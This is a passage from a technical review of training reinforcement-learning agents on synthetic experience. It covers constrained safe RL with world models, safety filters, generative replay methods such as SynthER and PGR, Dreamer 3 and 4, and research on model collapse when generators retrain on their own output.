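The best argument for training in imagination is that most of the trial and error happens where it can't hurt anyone. Shmueli and Shperberg compared CA-MAMBA with two constrained methods without a world model, on 24 combinations of a StarCraft battle and a cost limit. After 100,000 real steps, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both on 23 combinations and won more often on 22. The stronger constrained method typically needed 10 to 20 times as many real steps to catch up. With 50 times as many, it beat CA-MAMBA on both measures on 18 combinations.

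An agent can need fewer real steps without being safer on each one. On a four-legged robot controlled by two agents, CA-MAMBA accumulated a total cost of about 23,000 in a million steps. MACPO, one of the methods without a world model, accumulated 93,000 in ten million steps and ended with less than half the reward. But over the first million steps, MACPO was safer. CA-MAMBA's episodes exceeded their cost limits by a combined total of about 14,500, while MACPO's exceeded them by almost nothing, largely because MACPO's robot had barely learned to move. For a cost such as speeding, the lower total may matter most. If a single accident is unacceptable, CA-MAMBA's behaviour during that first million steps would rule it out.

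An agent can also train offline and then correct its policy in the environment, as in *FOSP*. On five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the FOSP agent's average cost per episode (the benchmark's measure of safety violations) was about 7.6 after offline training and 0.54 after 500,000 further steps in the simulator. SafeDreamer, trained the same way, went from about 7.8 to 1.0. These results fit the idea that policies trained on fixed data underestimate danger until outcomes in the environment correct them.

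Cao, Xin and colleagues then tested a real robot arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles it had not met in training. Before fine-tuning, the arm hit an obstacle in 50 per cent of 20 trials on one task and 60 per cent on another. The rate was 40 per cent during fine-tuning and 20 per cent on both tasks afterwards. The arm therefore became safer partly through the kind of collisions that imagined training is meant to avoid.

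### Adding a penalty for unfamiliar actions

Adding to the predicted cost of a dangerous action can help when the model predicts a cost of zero, whereas multiplying that prediction by a larger penalty has no effect. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced CAP, which adds κu to the predicted cost of each action. The uncertainty u is larger where the agent has less data. After each real episode, the weight κ rises if the cost was above the limit and falls if it was below.

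For environments with finite numbers of states and actions, the paper proves a guarantee with

u = √[ |S| / (8n) × ln(4K|S||A| / δ) ]

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, n is how often the agent has tried this action in this state, and K is the number of training episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the method produces during training keeps its expected cost within the limit.

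With 100 states, 4 actions, 100 episodes and δ = 0.05, u is about 1.4 after 100 tries and 0.14 after 10,000. In the example with two actions, a rarely tried unsafe action would now have a substantial predicted cost, which could be enough to keep the policy from choosing it. But safe actions that the agent has rarely tried receive the same penalty, and reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many tries. A robot with a camera will almost never see exactly the same state twice, so it cannot count visits this way. It needs an estimate of uncertainty instead, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

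### Correcting a safety estimate from observed errors

A safety filter monitors a robot's policy while it runs and takes over when an accident looks likely. To do this, it has to predict whether the robot can still avoid an accident from its current state. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) studies filters trained to do this on rollouts generated by a world model. If the world model understates a danger, such a filter may intervene too late.

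Their method compares each prediction with what happens next:

1. The filter measures the distance between the state it predicted and the state it infers from the new camera images.
2. From the errors so far, it sets a radius meant to contain about 80 per cent of future errors. The radius tends to widen after a miss and narrow otherwise, up to a maximum fixed in advance.
3. It predicts the next state under the policy's proposed action, then searches within the radius for the least safe state.
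4. If that state is too dangerous, a backup policy chooses the action instead.

They first tested this on a simulated car. Its world model had trained on 1,500 recordings of normal driving, but part of the test area was slippery and made the car go 1.5 times as fast. A rival filter relied on disagreement among an ensemble of networks. The networks still agreed even though they were all wrong, and the car crashed. With the new method, prediction errors rose as soon as the car entered the slippery area, and the filter steered it away from the obstacle in time.

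In 480 runs, a real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The filters had to prevent failures in recorded movements without spoiling successful ones. When the camera images were delayed, the new method prevented twice as many failures as the best competing method. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, the robot had the fewest accidents with the ensemble filter, but it often got stuck and didn't finish the task.

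The new method can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it cannot prevent an accident caused by the first error. Cao and Bansal state that it has no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem concerns the size of the errors, and it is weak with the settings used on the real robot. For a long run similar to the calibration runs, there is at least a 75 per cent chance that errors exceed the radius in no more than about 45 per cent of steps.

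### Hazards outside the cost function, and bad runs within the average

These methods reduce only the harms that the cost function measures. Wang and colleagues distinguish hazards that the designer left out of the cost function from hazards whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose a warehouse robot's cost function counts collisions with shelves but not with people. Even if a perfect world model predicted that the robot would knock someone over, the policy would still take that route if it were the fastest. More data or a better model can correct an underestimated cost, but someone has to change the cost function to include a missing hazard.

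To tell such cases apart, the survey divides a system's work into six stages: gathering data, keeping track of the current state, predicting outcomes, judging and choosing plans, acting, and learning from the results. It attributes a failure to the earliest stage where something relevant to safety went wrong. Omitting the person is a failure in judging plans. Underestimating a collision may be a failure of prediction, or of data gathering if the recordings contained no such collisions. Investigators can't tell which from the collision alone, so they need records of what the system observed, predicted and did.

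The wording of the limit also matters, because an average of at most one collision per episode allows a policy that has no collisions in 99 episodes and 100 in the next. To exclude this, a designer could limit the probability of a bad episode or set a rule that every episode must satisfy. An average limit rules out individual accidents only if the limit is zero and the measured quantity can't be negative, because then any accident with a positive probability would raise the average above zero.

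In CAP's "zero-training-violations guarantee", a violation means a policy whose expected cost is over the limit, so a single episode can still exceed it. CA-MAMBA's result is even weaker because it averages over all of training, which allows long periods of violation. Shmueli and Shperberg say a system that cannot tolerate any violation also needs a shield, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. A shield that relies on a learned safety model can fail when that model is wrong.

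Shields and filters can also make the next world model less safe. If the policy proposes driving forward, the filter brakes instead, and the log pairs "drive forward" with the harmless outcome, a model trained on that log will learn that driving forward is safe. Wang and colleagues warn about such records, although the study they cite tested how action labels affect a policy in simulation, not a retrained world model. Preventing this error requires logging the action the robot actually carried out.

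## Generators refitted to real data only

Many designers train the generator, or world model, only on real transitions and use its synthetic transitions to train the agent. Dyna-Q and MBPO both work this way. This keeps invented outcomes from adding errors to the generator's training data, although mislabelled logs of real outcomes can also introduce errors into the next generator. A false synthetic transition can still cause errors in the critic and the policy, but it is not used to train the next generator, as it would be if each generator trained on its predecessor's output.

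### Synthetic Experience Replay, step by step

SynthER, the method that Lu and colleagues introduced in *Synthetic Experience Replay*, has a separate buffer for each kind of data. Its generator is a diffusion model. In training, the model receives real transitions with random noise added and learns to remove the noise. To generate a transition, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, over 128 steps, until it has a complete state, action, reward and next state. An agent that is still collecting data repeats this cycle:

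1. The agent acts in the environment for 10,000 steps and stores the transitions in the real buffer.
2. The diffusion model trains on the real buffer.
3. The model generates a million transitions, which go into the synthetic buffer.
4. While the agent collects its next 10,000 transitions, the policy and critic make 20 updates per step, on batches drawn half from each buffer.

Suppose the model generates a false transition in step 3. The critic may train on it repeatedly during step 4, but the next refit of the model will not use it. If the synthetic buffer has a fixed size, newer samples will also push the false one out. However, the agent keeps the same critic throughout, so any damage to the critic lasts until other updates undo it.

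Lu and colleagues also tested the generator offline. They trained three algorithms on 5 million synthetic transitions instead of the recorded ones. On a standard collection of simulated walking and running robots, the algorithms' average scores were 60.0, 63.7 and 92.6, against 59.0, 62.1 and 92.9 with the real data. No earlier generator had matched real data on these datasets. On one dataset for a two-legged walker, an agent came close to its original performance when the generator was trained on only 3 per cent of the recordings, or roughly 60,000 transitions.

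The generator can fill the gaps between the 60,000 real transitions, which makes it harder for the critic to overfit, but it cannot add facts about the robot that those transitions lack. The usual alternative was to copy real transitions and add random noise. SynthER's samples were further from the recorded data than these noisy copies, yet they matched the simulator's physics more closely.

Older types of generator did much worse. On a dataset for a running robot, one algorithm scored 44.8 with the real data, 45.9 with the diffusion model's data, 27.1 with data from a variational autoencoder and 24.3 with data from a generative adversarial network. Standard statistics barely showed this gap. On a measure of how well the correlations between variables matched the real data, where 1 is perfect, the three generators scored 0.998, 0.979 and 0.981 respectively. A policy depends on the exact link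 between an action and its outcome, and a generator can evidently fail to reproduce much of that link even when its data's summary statistics look right.

Rare events are a weak point even for the diffusion model. In one dataset of expert walking, only about one transition in a million ended an episode early. Lu and colleagues note that these endings are hard to model, and a generator could omit them all with almost no effect on its statistics.

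When agents collected their own data, SynthER matched or beat REDQ, an algorithm designed for high replay ratios, on most of six tasks. The MAD-TD experiments later showed that SynthER could fail almost completely on harder tasks.

### Steering the generator towards chosen transitions

Because SynthER imitates its buffer, it generates common transitions often and rare ones seldom. Wang, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritized Generative Replay*, gave the generator a preference. Their method, PGR, computes a relevance score for every real transition, and the diffusion model learns to generate transitions with a given score. For a quarter of its training examples the score is missing, so the model also learns to generate without one. To produce new data, PGR asks for scores taken from the most relevant real transitions. At each denoising step it combines two predictions:

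ω × (prediction with the score) + (1 − ω) × (prediction without it)

A larger ω makes the samples fit the requested score more closely, at the cost of variety.

Wang and colleagues tried several scores on four Control Suite tasks. These are average returns over five runs, after 300,000 real steps on the finger task and 100,000 on the others:

| Score used for steering | Four-legged walk | Cheetah run | Reaching | Turning with a finger |
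|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SynthER) | 727 | 729 | 839 | 554 |
| Reward of the transition | 510 | 661 | 715 | 541 |
| Critic's estimate of future reward | 738 | 779 | 894 | 805 |
| Critic's error | 802 | 704 | 918 | 839 |
| Curiosity | 928 | 817 | 915 | 886 |

Steering towards high rewards did worse than no steering. Extra examples of standing at the goal do not teach an agent how to get there. Steering towards curiosity worked best overall. Curiosity is the error of a separate network that predicts the next state, so it is high for transitions that are still hard to predict.

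Steering narrows what the generator covers. Partway through training, PGR's samples occupied a largely separate region of the data from SynthER's. Half of each batch is real data, which is not steered, so familiar transitions remain in training. Halfway through training on three Gym tasks, Wang and colleagues checked 10,000 samples per task against the simulator. They found errors similar to SynthER's, even though PGR favors transitions that another network finds hard to predict.

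A score can also steer the generator towards something useless. Random noise is always hard to predict, so an agent may keep finding it novel. In a maze where a quarter of the agent's view was random pixels, the average return was 9.3 with ordinary curiosity and 21.9 with a score based on how hard a place is to reach from places the agent remembers.

SynthER and PGR could each use only a limited proportion of synthetic data. On the four-legged walking task, Wang and colleagues kept 128 real transitions in every batch and increased the number of synthetic ones. PGR still learned efficiently with 75 per cent synthetic data, but both methods failed catastrophically at 87.5 per cent. Since the amount of real data per batch was constant, the extra synthetic data seems to have caused the failure. The experiment covered only one task and used deliberately small diffusion models.

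That failure seems at odds with the offline results, where agents trained only on synthetic data. The offline generators probably had an easier task. Most of them learned from a large, fixed dataset before the agent started training, while an online generator starts with about 10,000 transitions and has to keep up with a changing policy. The offline algorithms also constrain the policy or the critic on unfamiliar actions.

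### Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4

Dreamer 3's policy has even less direct contact with real outcomes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes a world model that trains on real sequences from the replay buffer and a policy that trains only on imagined rollouts. These rollouts start from real states and last up to 16 steps. The critic trains on them with a weight of 1, and also on real rewards from the buffer with a weight of 0.3. The real rewards help in environments where the world model predicts rewards badly.

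The weights in the last layers of the reward predictor and the critic start at zero because random initial weights can predict large rewards that do not exist. The model also compresses large state variables with sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1,000 into about 6.9. This makes large numbers less likely to outweigh small ones in training, as they did when MBPO's model failed to learn the rewards.

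Dreamer 3 performed well on more than 150 tasks with a single set of settings. The runs lasted up to 200 million frames in Atari games and 100 million steps in Minecraft, where every agent found diamonds without human data. An agent can therefore train its policy on generated experience for a very long time without ruining the policy, as long as the world model keeps receiving real data.

Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent, learns only from recordings and receives no new real data. While its policy trains in imagination, Hafner and colleagues freeze the large network that generates the rollouts and update only the small parts that choose actions and estimate values. Freezing the generator keeps it from getting worse, but also leaves its errors uncorrected for the whole phase, during which the policy can learn to exploit them.

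The freeze matters because the policy and the world model share the large network. Updating the whole network brought a small extra benefit, but the world model then had to keep training on its original prediction task, because the policy's updates could otherwise have damaged it. The policy update also limits the effect of false rewards by using only whether an imagined outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much. A greatly overrated outcome still pushes the policy the wrong way, but no harder than a slightly overrated one.

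An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes Dreamer 4's success to a more powerful world model and 2,500 hours of varied human play. That success may not carry over to a robot with a few hours of recordings.

### Freezing the critic as well

A more recent method also keeps generated outcomes away from the critic. De Freitas, Ziakas and Russo (2026), in *Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models*, began with a policy, a critic and a world model trained on recordings of a simulated robot arm. They froze the critic and the world model, then repeated these steps 500,000 times:

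1. In the current state, the original policy proposes 32 actions, each a sequence of five small movements.
2. The method nudges each action slightly in the direction the critic prefers, simulates two steps ahead and keeps the action with the best critic scores.
3. The world model predicts where that action leads, and the transition joins a buffer that already holds the recordings.
4. The policy being trained learns to imitate actions drawn from this buffer.

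The next round starts from the predicted state, and the method returns to a recorded state after at most 40 predictions. The policy's update uses the state and action of each stored transition but not its predicted outcome. A wrong prediction can affect which action the method selects and which states follow, but it cannot change the critic.

Average success on three tasks was 51.6 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for ordinary offline training with the same number of updates. Most of the gain came from one task, moving a cube, where success rose from 84.0 to 90.7 per cent. When the policy imitated actions sampled from its own earlier version without the critic's guidance, the average fell to 42.2 per cent.

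The world model contributed little to the method's performance. On the cube task, nudging actions towards higher critic scores without any simulation reached 89.3 per cent, and de Freitas and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between this and the full method's 90.9 per cent. The model's predictions were also poor beyond a step or two. The average error after two steps was 6.1, while two typical states are about 7.4 apart. Yet returning to a recorded state before every prediction made no clear difference, perhaps because the policy never trained on the predicted outcomes.

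When generated transitions also updated the critic, success dropped to 30.7 per cent and varied widely between runs. This result fits the earlier evidence that false values cause much of the harm, but it is weak support because de Freitas and colleagues changed several parts of the training at once.

### The policy still chooses the real data

Synthetic transitions still affect a generator trained only on real data, because they shape the policy, and the policy determines which real transitions the agent collects.

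If a sticky door opens on one try in three, an agent that tries it five times early in training has about a 13 per cent chance of failing every time. If that happens, all five recorded transitions are accurate, but a generator fitted to them will predict that the door stays shut, and the agent will learn to walk past it. The real buffer then gains no new attempts at the door, so every later generator makes the same prediction, even after 100,000 steps.

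An agent without a generator can get stuck in the same way. Synthetic data may make this happen sooner, because its purpose is to allow many more updates per real step. The agent can settle firmly on avoiding the door before it gets a chance to try a sixth time.

Experiments with PGR give direct evidence that synthetic data changes what an agent later collects. On the four-legged walking task, Wang and colleagues measured the novelty of real transitions collected by PGR and SynthER agents. After the first round of training on synthetic data, the PGR agent was already visiting more novel states. Its real data became more varied as training went on, while SynthER's shifted towards familiar transitions. The novelty score came from a network trained on the PGR agent's experience. This should have made that agent's states look more familiar, so the true difference may be larger. The feedback was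 useful in this case because the designers had steered it towards exploration.

Refitting can also produce a world model that works only for the policy it was trained alongside. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained five Dyna-style agents, including Dreamer 3. The agents scored between −5.5 and 20.8 in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The researchers then froze each finished world model and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. In the real game, none of the new policies scored above −9.6. One agent, STORM, had scored 18.7, but the new policy trained in its world model scored −21.0. For the four agents tested on 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse than the originals in at least 22 games.

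The world models' rollouts looked consistent under each agent's own policy, but when an unrelated policy took over, balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason. These models had trained only on real data, so errors inherited from synthetic data cannot explain the failures. Each model seems to have been reliable mainly near the states its own policy visited, and new real data seems to have been correcting it as the policy changed.

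Missing data is only part of the explanation. The Pong ball is in many real frames, but it covers so few pixels that a model loses little accuracy by omitting it. Lu, Xia and colleagues added a penalty for errors in the ball's region and retrained the models on a fixed set of recordings. New policies trained in four of the five models scored 5.8 to 12.0 points higher, though all stayed far below the maximum. The researchers chose the penalty's strength using the same game scores, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

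They also tested the value of continual correction. Each agent trained for one and a half times the usual period. It went on collecting real data, but in some runs its world model stopped learning from that data partway through. The table gives the final scores:

| When the world model stopped learning | Dreamer 3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
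| At 50% of the usual period | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |
| At 75% | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| At 100% | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |

Dreamer 3 collapsed whenever its model stopped learning, while Simulus did slightly better with a frozen model. Freezing the model earlier did more harm to STORM but not to DIAMOND or TWISTER, which suggests that an outdated model is not the only problem. Each setting was run only once, so some of these differences may be chance. Continual correction matters for some agents, but the experiment does not show why others can do without it.

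### Returning the new policy's rollouts to the simulator

An agent that keeps interacting with its environment routinely updates its world model. But in robotics, the simulator is often a large video model that engineers train once. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from such fixed simulators towards ones that change together with the policy.

*World-VLA-Loop* is one of the few systems with measurements from real robots. Its world model generates video and predicts whether the robot has succeeded. For each task it starts with about 50 successful attempts and 50 near misses. The generated videos showed the correct outcome in 90 per cent of real-robot tests with the near misses and 54 per cent without them, because a model that has seen mostly successes tends to show a slightly misplaced grip succeeding.

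Each improved policy then adds its own real successes and near misses to the training set. These are the results of 30 physical trials per task:

| Task | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

In the first round, the policy also clearly exploited the world model. The model represented some movements around the cube inaccurately, and the policy learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly. Real recordings of the new policy gave the model examples of this behaviour, and the policy trained in the updated model pushed more precisely.

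*World-VLA-Loop* also restarts both networks in each round. The second world model begins from the same general checkpoint as the first, and the second policy from the same base policy. Neither inherits flaws through its predecessor's weights, so only real data passes from one round to the next.

The overall improvement is too large to dismiss as luck, but the evidence that the second round helped is weaker. Its gain on each task was four more successes in 30 trials, about the size of the expected random variation. The second world model also had more data than the first, so showing that the new policy's rollouts made the difference would require comparing them with an equal number of extra rollouts from the old policy.

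### Too few refits to reveal slow drift

None of these studies can rule out a slow decline in the generator. SynthER refitted its diffusion model every 10,000 steps in runs of 100,000 to 200,000 steps, or about 10 to 20 times per run. PGR's Control Suite runs had 10 to 30 refits, and *World-VLA-Loop* had two rounds. Dreamer 4 and the critic-guided method freeze their generators during policy training, so there are no refits over which drift could appear.

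If a generator's error grew by 1 per cent at each refit, it would be about 10 per cent larger after 10 refits and 2.7 times as large after 100. SynthER's final return on the four-legged walking task had a standard deviation of 12 per cent between runs, so even if a 10 per cent rise in error lowered the return by 10 per cent, the drop would be hard to notice.

Dreamer 3 did run for long enough, and its returns held up over as many as 200 million frames, which is good evidence against a steady decline of the whole agent. But returns are a poor measure of the world model itself, since the Pong agents scored well with models that were useless to a new policy. Detecting drift would require testing successive generators on the same held-out real transitions, including some from places the current policy no longer visits.

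## Generators retrained on their own output

When a generator is retrained on its own samples, each version learns partly or wholly from the output of the one before. Errors can then build up in the generator even if the agent's policy never changes. The resulting loss of quality or diversity is usually called *model collapse*. Most of the research concerns text and image generators, which have no actions or rewards, so its results need some adapting before they apply to an agent.

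### A normal distribution, copied a hundred times

The simplest generator is a normal distribution. The first generator is fitted by maximum likelihood to 100 real samples from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. Each later generator is fitted in the same way to 100 samples from the one before it.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the expected estimate is 99/100 of the variance of the distribution they came from. The expected variance therefore shrinks by 1 per cent a generation, to about 37 per cent of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100 generations. Most runs end lower, with a median of about 13 per cent, because a few runs with high variance raise the average.

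Dividing by 99 instead of 100, the usual statistical correction, keeps the expected variance at 1 but does not stop the collapse. Each generation still multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10 per cent fall followed by a 10 per cent rise leaves it at 99 per cent of its starting value. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 even with this correction. The mean also drifts, by about a tenth of the current standard deviation per generation, and nothing corrects it towards the true value.

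The extremes disappear long before the middle. In the original distribution, about 1 sample in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. Once the variance has fallen to 37 per cent of its original value, only about 1 in 1.4 million lies that far out, assuming the mean has not moved. The share within one original standard deviation has risen from 68 to 90 per cent, so a quick look at typical samples would suggest that the generator was working well.

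The same happens to separate events. Suppose an event has probability 1 in M and the generator draws M samples. The chance that none contains the event is about 37 per cent, whether M is a hundred or a billion. If none does, and the next generator copies the frequencies in the samples, it gives the event a probability of zero, and the event never returns. The expert walking data that Lu and colleagues used had about one early ending per million transitions. Even a generator that reproduced this rate exactly would produce no early endings in more than a third of its batches of a million transitions.

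Total collapse, where only one outcome is left, takes much longer. With two equally likely outcomes and 100 samples per generation, it takes about 140 generations on average, and the time grows in proportion to the number of samples. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) use a calculation of this kind in *Position* to argue that people could train trillions of language models before noticing the onset of total collapse. That may be reassuring about total collapse, but it is much less so about rare events, because a larger dataset only changes which events are rare enough to vanish in the first generation.

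### The founding experiment

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a generator loses information about rare outcomes, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. They trace both to three kinds of error: the samples are finite, the network may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best version of the network. The example with a normal distribution contains only the first kind.

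They tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, then divided that text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to fine-tune the next generation of the model. They repeated this procedure for later generations and ran each experiment five times.

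Perplexity on real text is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. It rose from about 20 to 28 when later generations of the model saw no original data. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance degraded only slightly. Later generations produced more of the text that the first model considered likely, but also some that the first model would never have written.

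The model did get worse, but it was still far from useless, since its perplexity before any fine-tuning was 115. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that perplexity in an earlier version of this experiment rose, fell again and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above its first value. Some of the lost variety may be due to beam search, the method used to generate the text, which looks for highly probable continuations and so discards unusual ones in every generation, in addition to those lost by chance.

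### Replacing old data or accumulating it

In the normal example, each generation trains only on the latest synthetic samples, which is called *replacing*. The alternative is *accumulating*, where each generation trains on all the data so far, including the original real data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two in linear regression, where exact formulas are possible.

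They start with T real examples. Each has d input features and a label equal to a weighted sum of the features plus random noise of variance σ². The first model estimates the weights. It then labels the same inputs again, with fresh noise, and the next model trains on those labels. If new labels replace old ones, the expected squared error after n generations is

n × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

Every generation adds the same amount of error because every model inherits its predecessor's mistakes in full. With accumulation, the error is

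(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

The tenth batch of labels makes up only a tenth of the training data, so its noise moves the fitted weights a tenth as far as the first batch's noise did and adds a hundredth as much squared error. However many batches are added, the total squared error from this noise never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first batch's contribution.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered an intermediate case, in which the dataset grows as fast as under accumulation but consists entirely of the latest model's output. The error then grows with the logarithm of n. As multiples of the first model's error, the three cases compare as follows:

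| Generation | Replacing | Growing dataset, latest output only | Accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

More data therefore slows the error's growth, but the error stays bounded only if the old data remains. The original examples can shrink as a share of the accumulated data, and by generation 100 they make up just 1 per cent of it.

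The experiments mostly agree. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on a collection of children's stories, and each generation of models produced a new collection of the same size. Replacing the earlier data with the new collection raised the test error for every model they tried, while adding the new collection to the earlier data left the error the same or lowered it. When a diffusion model of molecular shapes was retrained over eight generations, most of the damage from replacing the data occurred in the first generation trained on synthetic data.

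A generator of face images did less well. With replacement, it eventually produced a single face. With accumulation, the error still rose, though much more slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

The formulas may explain this, because they assume that errors average zero. But every fit might instead shift the result by the same amount b in the same direction, for example if a network always blurs fine detail. In a simple model where each generation estimates an average, the total shift after ten generations is then 10b with replacement and 2.9b with accumulation. Accumulation averages out random errors, but this systematic shift still grows with the logarithm of the number of generations and has no upper limit.

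The regression also understates the risk for world models because its inputs are always the original real ones, as if an agent only simulated recorded actions from recorded states. In a rollout, the states are synthetic too and can drift away from anything real.

### The lasting cost of a small synthetic share

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a conclusion that sounds much worse: even 1 per cent of synthetic data can cause collapse. They studied a single round of linear regression on a mixture. If n is the total number of examples and p the synthetic share, the test error is approximately

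σ²d/n + p²c²

Ignoring noise, c² measures how far the synthetic labels are from the correct ones. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second does not, because the fitted weights end up a fraction p of the way from the correct weights to the wrong ones however many examples there are.

Suppose d is 100, σ² is 1 and c² is 0.1, and the synthetic examples come from a separate source and double the size of the dataset. With 1,000 real examples, adding the synthetic ones reduces the error from about 0.11 to 0.08. With a million real examples, it raises the error from 0.0001 to 0.025. Synthetic data from the same source can therefore help an agent with little real experience and harm one with a lot. If only 1 per cent of the dataset were synthetic, the lasting error would be 0.00001, which most people would consider too small to call a collapse.

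Dohmatob and colleagues use "model collapse" to mean that a model stops improving as its dataset grows, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean that error grows without limit over the generations. Their results are compatible. When each generation's output is added to the earlier data, the error levels off at 1.64 times its first value however large the dataset becomes, so that model also stops improving.

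Giving synthetic examples less weight does not remove the problem. In the regression, the best weight for them approaches zero as the data grows. When Dohmatob and colleagues trained small language models on mixtures of original and generated stories, even a moderate share of generated stories slowed improvement. The researchers expected an eventual plateau but did not observe one.

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. Three define it by test error, which must rise sharply, rise at all or rise without limit. In four others, the generator loses variety, merges or drops whole categories, forgets rare examples or invents impossible ones. In the last, extra data becomes less useful. In one experiment, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues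 cited it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that error is unlikely to grow without limit in language models trained on web data, because developers keep their old data, but that some rare material will be lost. Two of them also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so they are not neutral, though the inconsistency they document is clear. They also note that nobody has connected the loss of rare examples to the choice between replacing old data and accumulating it. The π²/6 bound applies to average error, so it does not guarantee that a world model will keep predicting rare accidents.

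### Selecting which samples to keep

A designer can also check synthetic samples before the next generator trains on them. Suppose each new generator reproduces its training data but turns 5 per cent of the true transitions into false ones. If each generator trains only on the previous one's output, without checking, 40 per cent of transitions are false after ten generations, and the share approaches 100 per cent. If a verifier removes 90 per cent of the false transitions and keeps all the true ones, the false share settles at about 0.6 per cent. An imperfect check can therefore keep the false share low indefinitely, as long as it removes errors faster than the generator makes them.

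A verifier helps only if it recognises the generator's errors. If it accepts one kind of false transition as readily as true ones, those errors spread as if there were no verifier. Even a perfect verifier cannot bring back a rare valid transition once the generator has stopped producing it.

A biased selector causes a different problem. Let s(x) be the probability that it keeps sample x. If each generator reproduces the selected samples exactly, the probability of x after t generations is proportional to

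p₀(x) × s(x)ᵗ

where p₀ is the original distribution. Suppose valid transitions come in two equally common types, and the selector keeps 90 per cent of one and 80 per cent of the other. The favoured type makes up 76 per cent of the data after 10 generations and 99.7 per cent after 50. If a tenth of each training set is new real data, with the two types still equally common, its share settles at about 71 per cent. Real data limits the distortion here but does not remove it.

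A designer who keeps the rollouts with the highest predicted reward would favour errors that raise it, such as false shortcuts through walls, in every round. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes an entropy-based method that selects for variety instead, which improved image quality and generalisation in diffusion models. But selecting for variety can also keep errors, because false samples are often unusual. Dohmatob and colleagues noted in 2024 that curation still lacked a rigorous analysis.

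### When a generator cannot recognise its own output

Filtering out synthetic data is easy when every sample is labelled as real or synthetic, but surprisingly hard without any labels. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies the unlabelled case as a game. An opponent secretly chooses a language (an infinite set of valid strings) from a class that the generator knows. In each round, the opponent reveals either a valid string or one of the generator's own past outputs, and the generator then produces a string. The generator wins if, from some round onwards, all its outputs are valid and new. "Replay" here means that past outputs return to the data, not that an agent draws batches from a buffer.

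Ignoring any string that the generator has already produced is the obvious defence, but it can fail in two ways. The opponent can reveal one valid string and then only the generator's own outputs, so the generator learns nothing more. The opponent can also wait to reveal a valid string until the generator has produced it, so the defence discards genuine evidence.

Whether replay matters depends on how success is defined. If a fixed number of distinct examples is enough for every language in the class, the same number is still enough with replay. Racca and colleagues get this result by restricting what the generator may produce during an initial phase. If the number may depend on the language, some classes can be generated without replay but not with it. If the generator has to name a complete language from the class instead of producing one string at a time, replay can prevent it from succeeding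 even when the class is finite.

These are worst-case results against a hostile opponent, so they do not predict how often ordinary training fails. Unlike a developer collecting web text, an agent can also record which transitions came from the environment, but it loses this advantage if it stores real and generated transitions together without labels. Such labels would be easy to keep in *ParaAgent*, where the simulator adds its own responses to a cache of real ones.

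### Networks of generators

Some generators train on other generators' output as well as their own. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents such a system as a network, with an arrow from A to B if B trains on A's output. A source with no incoming arrows never changes, and may be either a supply of real data or a frozen model that once trained on real data.

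They prove, for linear regression and a broad class of other statistical models, that a model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from one that receives nothing from a stable source, even indirectly. A collapsed model has an error far above what the same amount of real data would give. In one of their examples, a model that trains only on itself collapses, and so does a second model that learns from both the first and a stable source. A third model trains only on synthetic data but does not collapse, because its teacher learns from stable sources.

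So training only on synthetic data does not always cause collapse. Dreamer 4, whose policy trains on a frozen world model, is in a similar position to the safe model.

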